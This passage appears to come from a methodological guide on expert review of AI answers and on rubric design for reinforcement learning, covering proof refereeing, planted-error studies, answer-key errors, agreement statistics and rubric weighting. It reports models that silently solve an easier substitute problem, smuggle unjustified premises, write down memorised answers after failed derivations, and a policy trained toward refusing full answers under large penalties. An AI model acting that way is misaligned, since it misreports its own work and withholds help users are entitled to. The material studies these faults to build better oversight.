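Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this premise smuggling. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those First Proof had tested, write eight proofs for three of the questions. They confirmed no fabricated citations, but by their own reading all eight proofs relied on at least one unjustified premise. They also built an automatic check that searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and used an AI judge to decide whether the claim needed support. It caught the problem in four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the model had applied a real theorem or a familiar manipulation where it isn't valid, without using such a phrase. To catch those, a reader has to know the theorem's conditions and compare them with the problem, as the clinician did with the albumin.

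### Known cases, sizes and units

Experts often test a general claim on a case where they already know the answer or can work it out quickly. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of independent variables, each of which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The task is to find every p for which the average is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights. With p = 0.6 and two equal weights, the average reaches 0.6 only if both variables are 1. The probability of that is 0.36, which is less than 0.6, so p = 0.6 fails. With p = 0.4 and three equal weights, at least two variables must be 1, and the probability of that is 0.352, so p = 0.4 fails too. The same calculations with two and three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. A reviewer who had done them could reject an answer that included any of the excluded values without reading its proof.

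Referees also checked individual steps this way. The UCLA harness's solution to Problem 3 depended on a comparison lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample to it. They also found that a slightly weaker form of ChatGPT's version of the lemma would have implied a form of Csóka's conjecture, which was open at the time. A lemma that an answer cites in passing but that would settle a known open problem is probably false, or at least not proved in the cited source.

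Checking how quantities scale takes even less special knowledge. Momus's solution to Problem 4 states two inequalities about four-dimensional boxes on its first page. A referee imagined enlarging all the boxes by a factor c and saw that the left sides grow as c⁴ and the right sides as c⁵. Doubling every length multiplies the left side by 16 and the right by 32, so an inequality that holds at one size will fail at another. The claim that a cube's volume in cubic centimetres always exceeds its surface area in square centimetres has the same flaw. It is true of a 10 cm cube (1,000 against 600) and false of a 1 cm cube (1 against 6). In the inequalities that Problem 4 asks for, both sides grow at the same rate.

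Both kinds of check work on the phenytoin formula. At a normal albumin of 4.5 g/dL, the denominator is 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.1 = 1, so the formula correctly leaves the level unchanged. But many laboratories report albumin in grams per litre, and in those units the patient's albumin is 20. Entering 20 gives an adjusted level of about 2 mg/L, which looks like a severe underdose. A clinician would see at once that this is impossible, because correcting for low albumin can only raise the level above the measured 8 mg/L.

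### What the answer leaves out

A reader has to compare an answer with something outside it to notice an omission. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the scientists could compare the answers with their own papers, and omissions were among the errors they reported most. Before they saw the checklist, eight of the ten had pointed out answers that missed a paper's main point.

In the earlier phase of the study, three experts and a developer of language systems worked out the list of errors together. In one answer, the system described how engineers had tested a microphone array before using it. The developer noted that the answer lacked detail. The expert, who had written the paper, knew that it left out the first and main test, which belonged to the series that led to most of the improvements to the array.

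The final list has 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misread questions, failures to combine several papers, formatting problems and system failures. The system ran on Mixtral-8x7B, a small model from 2023, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make each error, but its list of things to look for is less dated.

An answer can also be accurate and complete but address a different question from the one asked. One scientist asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, which bend light with fine surface patterns, and received a description of what the optics do and where people use them. The scientist said, "none of it's wrong. But it's not the question that was asked". Banerjee and Bhattacharjee found the same fault in the first batch of First Proof, where a model replaced the polynomials in one question with a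 better-known family without saying so, and solved that problem instead. In the second batch, the UCLA harness answered Problem 4 with a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. A reviewer can catch this by rereading the question after the answer and comparing the two word by word, although knowing which words matter takes some expertise.

The last fault that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe is an omission between correct steps. In a symplectic geometry problem, the model had to determine whether a surface made of flat faces can always be smoothed in a particular way. It correctly showed how to smooth the surface near each corner but never checked that the separate smoothings agree where they meet. Someone who verified the proof line by line would miss this gap, because every written step is correct.

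### When a correct answer looks wrong

Experts also have to accept correct answers that are badly written or differ from the reference answer. The referees of Problem 7 agreed that the UCLA harness's solution was not fit to publish. It was far too long, and it relied throughout on the word "admissible" without defining it. They worked out what the word must mean, found the argument correct and asked for minor revisions. On Problem 5, ProofCouncil took a different route from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless, but a judge that graded by similarity to the reference answer might have marked it down.

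Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, recorded an AI judge making this kind of mistake. They had Claude Opus 4.6 prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements* three times, and an AI judge compared each proof with the one in Thomas Heath's English translation. The automatic checks flagged 29 of the 1,395 proofs as wrong. Two of the study's authors, both trained in mathematics, reviewed those 29, agreed that 26 were wrong and overturned the other 3 verdicts. They did not review most of the proofs that the judge had accepted, so the study doesn't show how many errors the judge missed.

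All three overturned verdicts concerned Propositions 9.9 and 9.10. Proposition 9.9 is about sequences that start at 1 and multiply by the same number at each step, such as 1, 4, 16, 64. If the second number is a square, so are all the later ones. Heath's reference proof also covers cubes. The AI's proofs did not, and the judge marked them as incomplete because it took everything in the reference proof to be part of the task. According to Li and colleagues, the propositions mention only squares, so the AI had proved exactly what they required.

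In printed editions of Heath's translation, both propositions have a second sentence, about cubes, which the dataset that Li and colleagues used seems to have left out. The experts were right about the propositions the AI received, but the judge would have been right if the AI had been given Heath's full text. Nobody can therefore tell which verdict is correct from the proofs alone.

People must still answer the same question when they use formal proof checkers, and *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) argues that settling the statement and its assumptions is now the real work of review. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and within a day several independently written proof checkers had accepted it. The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, two organisations that support the Lean proof language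 and its mathematical library, then certified that the proof was correct and, separately, that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis.

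## How reliable experts are and how to organise their review

Experts sometimes judge answers wrongly, and teams seldom learn how often, because they usually have nothing better to compare the verdicts with. One way to find out is to plant known mistakes in the material and count how many the expert catches.

### Specialists checking claims in their own fields

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted errors in long AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD students who had published as first author in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own area and, from the AI reports on those questions, chose the three they felt most confident checking. The students then judged whether the published literature supported, contradicted or left open each of about 40 claims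 per report. They had a reason to try, because full pay depended on passing a hidden quality check.

About a quarter of the items were planted claims, with roughly four unsupported claims for every supported one. The researchers made the unsupported ones by altering real sentences from the reports to imitate mistakes they had seen AI systems make, such as crediting a finding to the wrong source, reversing cause and effect, or dropping a qualifier. The supported ones were narrow claims whose citations had been checked by a language model and then by a person.

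Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of the planted claims right, although they reported high confidence. In each of three more rounds, an AI agent checked the same claims and submitted a verdict with evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The expert then decided whether to change the label.

| Round | What the experts did | Planted claims right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Judged alone | 60.8% |
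| 1 | Ruled on objections from a general search agent running GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | Ruled on objections from a specialised checker running GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | Ruled on objections from the same checker running GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues call this procedure audit-then-score because they score an agent only after the expert has ruled on its objections. They conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers.

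The unaided experts judged 87 of the test set's 143 planted claims correctly, which gives the 60.8%. Because 120 of the claims were false, rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. The experts caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims. The low end assumes they judged all 23 true claims correctly, leaving 64 false ones caught, and the high end assumes they judged no true claims correctly, so all 87 were false ones. Their overall accuracy isn't enough to narrow that range or to calculate their J.

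The 39% figure is not an error rate for ordinary expert labels, because the researchers designed the false claims to look like plausible slips. Among the other test claims, only 27% turned out to be unsupported. The experts also had little time. They spent a little over 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim across all rounds, while a single hard claim can take hours. There were apparently only five experts in the test, since it used 15 reports at three per expert.

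The agents contributed to the later improvement, but the experts did more than copy them. In the first audit round, the agent alone was right about 104 of the 143 planted claims (73%), while the experts were right about 115 after ruling on its objections. They accepted 32 of the 40 corrections they should have accepted, and kept their own verdict in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and the agent was wrong. On 16 claims the expert and the agent were both wrong, and the audit fixed none of these because the agent raises no objection when it agrees with a wrong label.

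Some of the gain may not have required an expert. When one agent ruled on another's verdicts, the result was more accurate than the original verdicts in every pairing. The study also had no control round in which experts took a second look without an agent, so part of the improvement could come from looking again. It is still good evidence that a single unaided review by one specialist is a poor ground truth for claims like these. Ruling on a specific objection with its evidence attached seems easier than finding the objection.

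### What seeing the AI's verdict does to a reviewer

An AI's objection can also be wrong, and a reviewer has to notice when it is. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 raters who had teaching experience. The raters first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI judge's score and reasoning for each quality, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones at least two points away from the original, and kept 26 of these planted errors after screening.

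Raters clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted false scores and 10% of the correct ones. If every other response counts as acceptance, they accepted 90% of the correct scores and 56% of the false ones, a difference (J) of 0.34. They caught 55% of the planted scores that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They missed planted scores that were too harsh more often than those that were too generous.

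The raters seldom changed their own scores, revising 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was false and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad AI verdict without acting on it. But a rater who recognises that the AI's score is false has no reason to change their own score if it was already correct. The low revision rate is more of a problem where the AI was right and the rater was wrong.

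On the scores that the researchers had not changed, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's output. However, one researcher set the reference scores after reading the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when measured against reference scores that did not take the AI into account. Here too, no group rated the videos a second time without help.

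In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers made an initial guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

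Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in the second wave of the study, which paid them a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They got 73% or 74% right, slightly less than if they had always agreed with GPT-4. A separate group of ten people who never saw an AI answer also got 73%, and its two best members outscored all 106 of the other participants. Ten people are too few to say much about the average effect, but some non-experts could clearly do better than they would by deferring to GPT-4.

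In an earlier experiment with 192 people, half the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning a chatbot. This produced no significant gain overall, but in an exploratory analysis these participants did better on the questions the chatbot had got wrong. A team that shows reviewers an AI's argument for one verdict could reasonably also show them the best argument for the other.

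The freelancers weren't experts, so the result may not apply to specialists. The experts in *DeepFact* rejected most of the bad objections they saw, and they had researched each claim before an agent commented on it. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that doing the research first explains the different results, but asking reviewers to finish their research before they see any AI verdict takes little extra effort.

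### Errors that reviewed answer keys still contain

Few answer keys are likely to get more expert attention than the one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark, and other experts reviewed each problem. Even so, second reviews of a random sample, reported at launch, found errors in about 1 problem in 20 (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*).

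In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The share of problems with errors was 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page, which records the June update. Epoch AI had added problems since 2024, so the two rates don't cover exactly the same set, but the original reviewers clearly missed many errors. The hardest problems were no worse than the rest, as 19 of 50 needed correction or removal, compared with 128 of the other 300.

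Some of the errors were not subtle. One of the first problems released to the public contained a formula that made no sense, according to a comment thread in *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. The problem's author confirmed this after a reader pointed it out.

An answer checker that works from a wrong key rejects correct responses and rewards any that repeat the mistake.

The contributors to a smaller project caught their errors sooner. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers. After an AI review flagged 16 possible problems, they revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and withdrew 3. They corrected four more answers after comparing the answer key with later model runs. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth matched neither the model's answer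 nor the original key. So when a strong model disagrees with the key, somebody should work the problem again rather than just pick one of the two answers.

Peer reviewers also miss mistakes in published research. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in AI papers that had passed peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263. About one in six of the reports they examined was a false alarm, so a person still has to check them.

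An AI review can miss errors that a better-organised one finds. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes OSVerify, which divides refereeing between two agents. The first breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors. The second examines each proposal and classifies it as not real, minor or substantial. The first agent can flag possible errors liberally because the second filters out the false alarms, and a model that can't find an error unprompted can often recognise one when shown where to look.

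Liu's case studies include an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in an early draft. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. In another case, it found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

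Liu chose these examples to illustrate the group's own tools, and they show what OSVerify found, not what it missed. The developers also tested it on 94 solutions to First Proof problems, using a deliberately weak model and allowing it to reject at most 5% of the valid solutions. OSVerify rejected 58% of the invalid solutions and let through the other 42%. A vote among 16 separate judgements rejected 36%, and a single judge could meet the 5% limit only by accepting everything.

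### Organising the review

The first step is to match each reviewer to a narrow topic. In a pilot for *DeepFact*, a specialist in reinforcement learning for language models was slower and made more errors when checking a report about retrieval, another topic within the same field. Senior researchers often missed fine details that current PhD students caught. A team should therefore ask what each expert has worked on recently and let them decline tasks outside that area.

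At least two experts should then judge each item without seeing each other's verdicts or an AI's. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict tends to adopt it. Huang and colleagues noticed that second annotators with slightly mismatched expertise often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate. When only one person is qualified, having that person judge the item twice, some weeks apart, may be better than adding a colleague who will defer.

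Experts should give written reasons for each verdict. The Leipzig contributors had to write out a full solution after submitting their answer, and in several cases this exposed a mistake in the question. Written reasons also show whether two experts disagree about the facts or are applying different standards, as First Proof's referees sometimes did. The team needs more evidence to resolve a factual disagreement, but if the standards differ, it has to decide what it wants to reward.

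Planted errors show how far to trust the results of a review. They should imitate mistakes that the policy actually makes, and a second person should confirm that each one is a mistake. The team also needs to plant correct items, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything will look perfect. It should report how often reviewers reject the planted errors and how often they accept the correct items, either separately or as J, rather than as a single accuracy figure. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 30 of them, the 95% margin of error around that 60% is about 14 percentage points either way. Spreading the planted items through the session helps, since attention fades over long sessions.

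When the experts disagree, someone else should settle the dispute by reading both sets of reasons without knowing who wrote them. AI objections can be included at this stage, in the same form as the human ones. OpenAI's FrontierScience (2025), a benchmark of expert-written science questions, uses a similar process in which one specialist writes a question, another reviews it, and they resolve their disagreements before the question is revised. If the budget doesn't cover every dispute, auditing a sample still helps. When Huang and colleagues simulated auditing only half of the disputes in each round, accuracy after three rounds was 85.3% instead of 90.9%.

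A team that examines only disputes between the experts and the AI will miss the errors they share, like the 16 in *DeepFact*'s first audit round. It should set aside some of the budget for a fresh specialist, given more time, to check a random sample of items on which the experts and the AI agree.

Finally, labels have to stay open to revision. That means keeping the reasons with each label, numbering the versions of the set, and re-scoring every verifier when the labels change. When Huang and colleagues ran their checker on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, it disagreed with the labels on 29 of 188 claims, for an apparent accuracy of 84.6%. They audited those disagreements and found that most came from problems with the labels or the evidence behind them, which raised the estimate to 94.7%. The new figure is probably too high, since nobody audited the claims on which the checker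 and the label agreed.

If the same AI keeps raising the objections that prompt revisions, the labels can drift towards that AI's judgements. Huang and colleagues plan a fresh expert audit whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts. On their test set, the first round took 65.5% of the expert time, and the three audit rounds together took the other 34.5%.

### What agreement measures

Teams often report how often their experts agree. Suppose two graders each judge the same 200 rubric criteria as met or not met.

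| | Grader B: met | Grader B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: met | 110 | 20 | 130 |
| Grader A: not met | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

They agree on 160 of the 200, or 0.80. But each says "met" 65% of the time, so they would often agree even if they were guessing at those rates. Both would say "met" with probability 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225 and "not met" with probability 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, so the total probability of agreeing by guessing is 0.545.

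Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.255 / 0.455, or about 0.56. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa depends on how common each verdict is. If the graders had both said "met" on 150 criteria and both said "not met" on 10, with the same 40 disagreements, they would still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement would rise to 0.745 and kappa would fall to about 0.22. A team comparing kappas from two rubrics should therefore look at the full tables as well.

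Neither number measures how often the graders are right. If each criterion has one correct verdict, exactly one grader is wrong in every disagreement. The 40 disagreements in the example therefore mean that at least 40 of the 400 individual verdicts are wrong, an average error rate of at least 10%. The true rate could be much higher, because both graders could be wrong about any of the 160 criteria on which they agree.

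One of the videos that Dong and colleagues used, about cell division, placed DNA copying in the wrong phase. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge flagged the error. After the raters had all seen the AI's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles many raters. Dong and colleagues count this rise in the AI's favour, but people who consult the same source tend to agree more whether or not the source is right.

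### When an expert can only rule an answer out

Some questions span more fields than any one expert knows. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, give the example of a cardiologist who can't name a patient's disease but can rule out a heart condition. They show that a team can estimate a model's accuracy from such partial verdicts, even if nobody knows the right answers.

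Take a multiple-choice question with K options. The team picks one option at random and asks a specialist in that option's field whether it is correct. If the specialist says yes, the team has an ordinary label. If the specialist says no, the team knows one wrong option, and each of the K − 1 wrong options was equally likely to be the one tested. When the model's answer is wrong, the specialist will therefore have ruled out that particular answer once in K − 1 times. When it is right, a reliable specialist never rules it out. If q is the share of these questions on which the specialist ruled out the model's answer, then

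accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × q

With five options and q = 0.06, the estimated accuracy is 1 − 4 × 0.06 = 0.76.

The estimate is noisier than one from full answers. To get the same precision, a team needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, where A is the model's accuracy. In this example, that is about five times as many. The estimate is also more sensitive to mistakes. If specialists wrongly rule out the model's correct answer on one extra question in a hundred, it falls by four percentage points.

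The method measures a model's average accuracy over many questions, so it can't show that any single answer is correct. If the cardiologist has ruled out heart disease and the model said kidney disease, the model may still be wrong. If a team rewards every answer that no specialist has ruled out, it will accept wrong answers in fields where it has no specialist.

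## Writing a rubric that wrong answers fail

If a rubric's criteria describe only the visible features of good work, a wrong answer with those features gets full marks, as it might from a non-expert reader. In *Your Rubric Was Written by Someone Who Has Never Done the Job*, Auriel contrasts two rubrics for a legal contract. An engineer who has spent an afternoon searching the web might check that the contract exists, has the expected sections and is about the right length, but a worthless contract could pass all of these checks. A senior lawyer would check that the governing law fits the jurisdiction and that a court in the relevant state would enforce the non-compete clause.

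A team can avoid this by writing the rubric from wrong answers as well as good ones:

1. Collect real answers that look good but are wrong.
2. Have an expert name what is wrong with each.
3. Turn each fault into a criterion that a judge can decide.
4. Weight the criteria by the consequences of failing them.
5. Add penalties for dangerous errors.
6. Score known good and bad answers, and revise the rubric until it ranks them correctly.

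### Which wrong answers to collect

The most useful wrong answers are those that the current rubric scores highly, because they have the most influence on training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why. If training maximises a reward r while penalising drift from the original model, the ideal result is a policy in which

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

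where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. After training, about 63% of the policy's responses will come from what was the top tenth, and less than 1% from the bottom half. A rubric can therefore rank poor answers in the wrong order without doing much harm, but if it gives a wrong answer 0.95, such answers will become common.

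Zhang and colleagues built a refinement procedure on this result. GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric from the prompt, then receives the two responses that score highest under it. It revises the criteria to capture differences between them and repeats the process with the new top two. In one medical example, two responses correctly diagnosed an infected blood clot behind the eyes and tied at 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. After GPT-4.1 added a criterion about imaging and made some other changes, the scores were 25 and 22 out of 27.

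To test the procedure, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubrics refined in different ways. The win rates below are against a stronger version of the same model. The benchmark scores run from 0 to 1 and come from HealthBench and the finance part of PRBench.

| Responses used to refine the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
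| None | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
| One pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four pairs from a stronger model | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four pairs from many strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, so the win rates partly measure how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The benchmark scores also rose, though by less, and they are better evidence because they are based on experts' criteria. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data.

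No expert takes part in this loop. GPT-4.1 can find a difference between two responses, but the difference may be stylistic, and both responses may share a mistake. A team that wants to catch wrong answers should give the top-scoring responses to a specialist and ask which are wrong, where each goes wrong, and what would happen to someone who acted on it.

For *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues had specialists at the investment company Vanguard grade about 100 rewritten search queries from 0 to 2 and explain each grade. The specialists repeatedly cited the same four qualities, such as whether the rewrite preserved what the user wanted to know, and the team made these the rubric's criteria. Before using the rubric in training, the team compared its scores with expert grades that had been set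 aside.

### Criteria that a judge can decide

The expert's explanation has to become a statement that the judge can check without the expert's knowledge. "Interprets the phenytoin level correctly" is a poor criterion because the judge has to know the pharmacology. "States that the low albumin makes the total level misleading" is better because the judge only has to find the statement in the response. Zhang and colleagues similarly told GPT-4.1 to test one thing per criterion, include the expected fact or value, and not penalise the same error twice.

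Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, also recommend splitting criteria as finely as is practical. They work for Surge AI, which sells expert-written rubrics, but following this advice doesn't require buying them. Splitting can go too far. If one criterion rewards mentioning albumin and another rewards saying the total is misleading, a wrong answer that merely repeats the albumin result will earn credit for the first, so the fact and its significance belong in a single criterion.

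Some criteria are ambiguous even to experts. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience and a panel of three language models judged the same 4,052 rubric items. Pairs of analysts agreed 81% of the time, with a mean kappa of 0.62. The analysts disagreed among themselves on 17% of the items on which the models were unanimous, compared with 60% of those on which the models were split. A team can therefore have several models judge the items in a draft rubric, then rewrite the ones on which the models disagree. Dropping those items instead is riskier, because the ones that require expertise may be the first removed.

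A criterion can also reward the fault it was meant to penalise. Gunjal and colleagues meant to word every fault positively, so that avoiding it earned credit. But one of their sample rubrics, for a question about giving bicarbonate to a patient whose blood is too acidic, has a "pitfall" criterion that describes the mistake itself: failing to mention the risk of overcorrection when giving the full calculated amount. Read literally as a positive criterion, it credits a response that makes the mistake. Scoring one deliberately bad answer would expose the problem.

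### Weights and penalties in the phenytoin case

Here is a first draft of a rubric for the phenytoin question, in which low albumin makes an adequate drug level look too low.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Notes that the low albumin makes the total level misleading | +5 |
| Concludes that the adjusted level is in range and does not raise the dose | +5 |
| Asks for a free level | +3 |
| Has a clear layout | +1 |
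| Raises the dose on the basis of the total level | −8 |

Suppose an answer explains the albumin problem, recommends measuring a free level and is well laid out, but also recommends a higher dose in the meantime. If the rubric's last line is reworded as "does not raise the dose on the basis of the total level" and weighted +8, the weights total 22. The answer earns 5 + 3 + 1 = 9 points and scores 9/22, or about 0.41. If the line stayed a penalty of −8, the answer would score 1/14, or about 0.07, but would rank the same among other answers.

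Without the second and last criteria, this answer would score 9/9, because the remaining criteria only check for good content and the answer contains all of it. A clinician would still reject the answer because its recommendation could poison the patient.

The weights should reflect that consequence. An answer that recommends raising the dose loses 13 of the 22 points, 5 for missing the right conclusion and 8 for the harmful advice. An answer that gives no view on the dose loses only the 5. This breaks the rule against penalising an error twice, but it ensures that harmful advice is penalised more than an unhelpful answer.

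Machine-written rubrics can penalize a dangerous answer far too little. In the bicarbonate example, the reference answer calculates a total requirement of 780 mEq but recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too fast is dangerous. The rubric has 22 positive points and takes off 1 for the pitfall. An answer that recommends all 780 could earn 13 points for its formula, arithmetic and use of the patient's data, lose 1, and score 12/22, or 0.55. During training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these points with fixed weights for each category of criterion, but the answer could still have earned about half marks.

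In one experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, removing all the pitfall criteria, which penalize mistakes, left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. Removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall criteria had no effect because a model writing a rubric has trouble predicting which serious mistakes the model being trained will make. A rubric writer that sees real wrong answers doesn't have to predict those mistakes. An average score is also a poor test of penalties, because a rare but dangerous error hardly changes it.

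Some faults should fail an answer outright. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write peer reviews, sets hard constraints for severe faults such as inventing content that isn't in the reviewed paper. A clinical team could give zero to any answer that recommends a dangerous dose, whatever else it says. The judge has to be very reliable on that criterion, because one mistaken verdict can fail a good answer.

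### Trying the rubric on known answers

Before using the phenytoin rubric, a team can test it on answers that an expert has already ranked. The trial below uses positive wording throughout and assumes that every answer except the blank one is clearly laid out.

| Trial answer | First draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the albumin problem, adjusts the level to 16 mg/L, keeps the dose, asks for a free level | 22/22 = 1.00 | 26/26 = 1.00 |
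| Explains the albumin problem and keeps the dose until a free level is available, without using the formula | 17/22 = 0.77 | 26/26 = 1.00 |
| Explains the albumin problem and asks for a free level, but raises the dose | 9/22 = 0.41 | 9/26 = 0.35 |
| Only tells the reader to ask the prescriber | 9/22 = 0.41 | 13/26 = 0.50 |
| Blank | 8/22 = 0.36 | 12/26 = 0.46 |
| Says that 8 is below 10 and raises the dose | 1/22 = 0.05 | 1/26 = 0.04 |

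The first draft wrongly takes 5 points from the second answer for not using an imprecise formula, although waiting for a direct measurement is at least as sound. It also gives the dangerous answer the same score as the unhelpful one and a higher score than a blank page. The revision changes the second criterion to "advises keeping the current dose for now" and raises the penalty from 8 to 12. The dangerous answer can earn 9 points from the other criteria, so the penalty has to exceed 9 for that answer to score below a blank page.

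Too large a penalty can instead train the policy to avoid giving full answers. Suppose a policy gets the dose wrong half the time when it tries to give a full answer, but can always tell the reader to ask the prescriber. On the scale where the penalty is negative, a full correct answer earns 14 points, an answer with the wrong dose earns 9 minus the penalty, and referring the reader to the prescriber earns 1. Once the penalty exceeds 21, the policy gets a higher average reward by never trying. A team can check whether it is close to that point by scoring real answers from the policy under a range of penalties.

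A larger trial needs more known answers than an expert can write from scratch. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 HealthBench prompts, each with an answer that practitioners had approved, and made a worse version of each answer through controlled edits. They measured how often a judge scored the approved answer higher. A prompt-specific rubric made judges of every size they tested more accurate, and helped small judges most. Edited answers make a convenient first test, but they may be easier to reject than the policy's own mistakes.

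*Into the Unknown* (2026) measures what a rubric misses. Scientists criticised AI-written follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which system wrote them. The study calculated rubric coverage, the share of those criticisms that at least one criterion addressed, and how often the automatic verdict agreed with the expert on the covered criticisms. The two figures distinguish a missing criterion, which the team has to write, from a poor judgement, which may call for clearer wording or a better judge.

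Rubric writers should set some answers aside while drafting the criteria and use them only for the final test. A rubric revised until it ranks ten answers correctly may still fail on an eleventh.

### When the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong

Criteria for a final answer can't detect when the policy reached a correct answer by invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies this problem in a 4-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its final answers were correct. Four annotators with substantial training in mathematics read its solutions to competition problems and sorted the invalid ones into six types. In one type, the miracle step, the model fails to derive the correct answer but abruptly writes it down. The model may have memorised the answer. When the researchers made it answer without showing its work, the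 correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% of the other invalid solutions.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, with criteria aimed at these faults. For example, a solution had to check the conditions for an operation, give enough evidence for a general claim, and connect each step to the next. The rubrics also had to accept any valid method, even one that differed from the reference solution. A small reward model, trained on Gemini's scores, then applied the rubrics during reinforcement learning.

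The table compares how often four of the six types of fault appeared in correct answers from the two trained models. The other two types were generalising from a few cases and reaching the right number by coincidence, such as "simplifying" 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes.

| Fault | Example | Trained on answers | Trained on rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked condition | Divides by x without checking that x is not zero | 232 | 113 |
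| Unproved assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the right case | 213 | 167 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct answer after a failed derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Harmless error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value | 67 | 118 |

Harmless errors increased, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote longer solutions and so had more chances to make mistakes. The share of AIME problems that the model solved with valid reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. It reached the right answer on another 21.3% of the problems, but never by valid reasoning.

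Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the reward model's training scores and checked the final solutions, so the same errors could have affected every stage. The team compared Gemini's checks with human verdicts on 859 solutions. Gemini accepted 83% of the valid solutions and 3% of the invalid ones, for a J of about 0.80. The small reward model was less accurate, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks had invalid reasoning.

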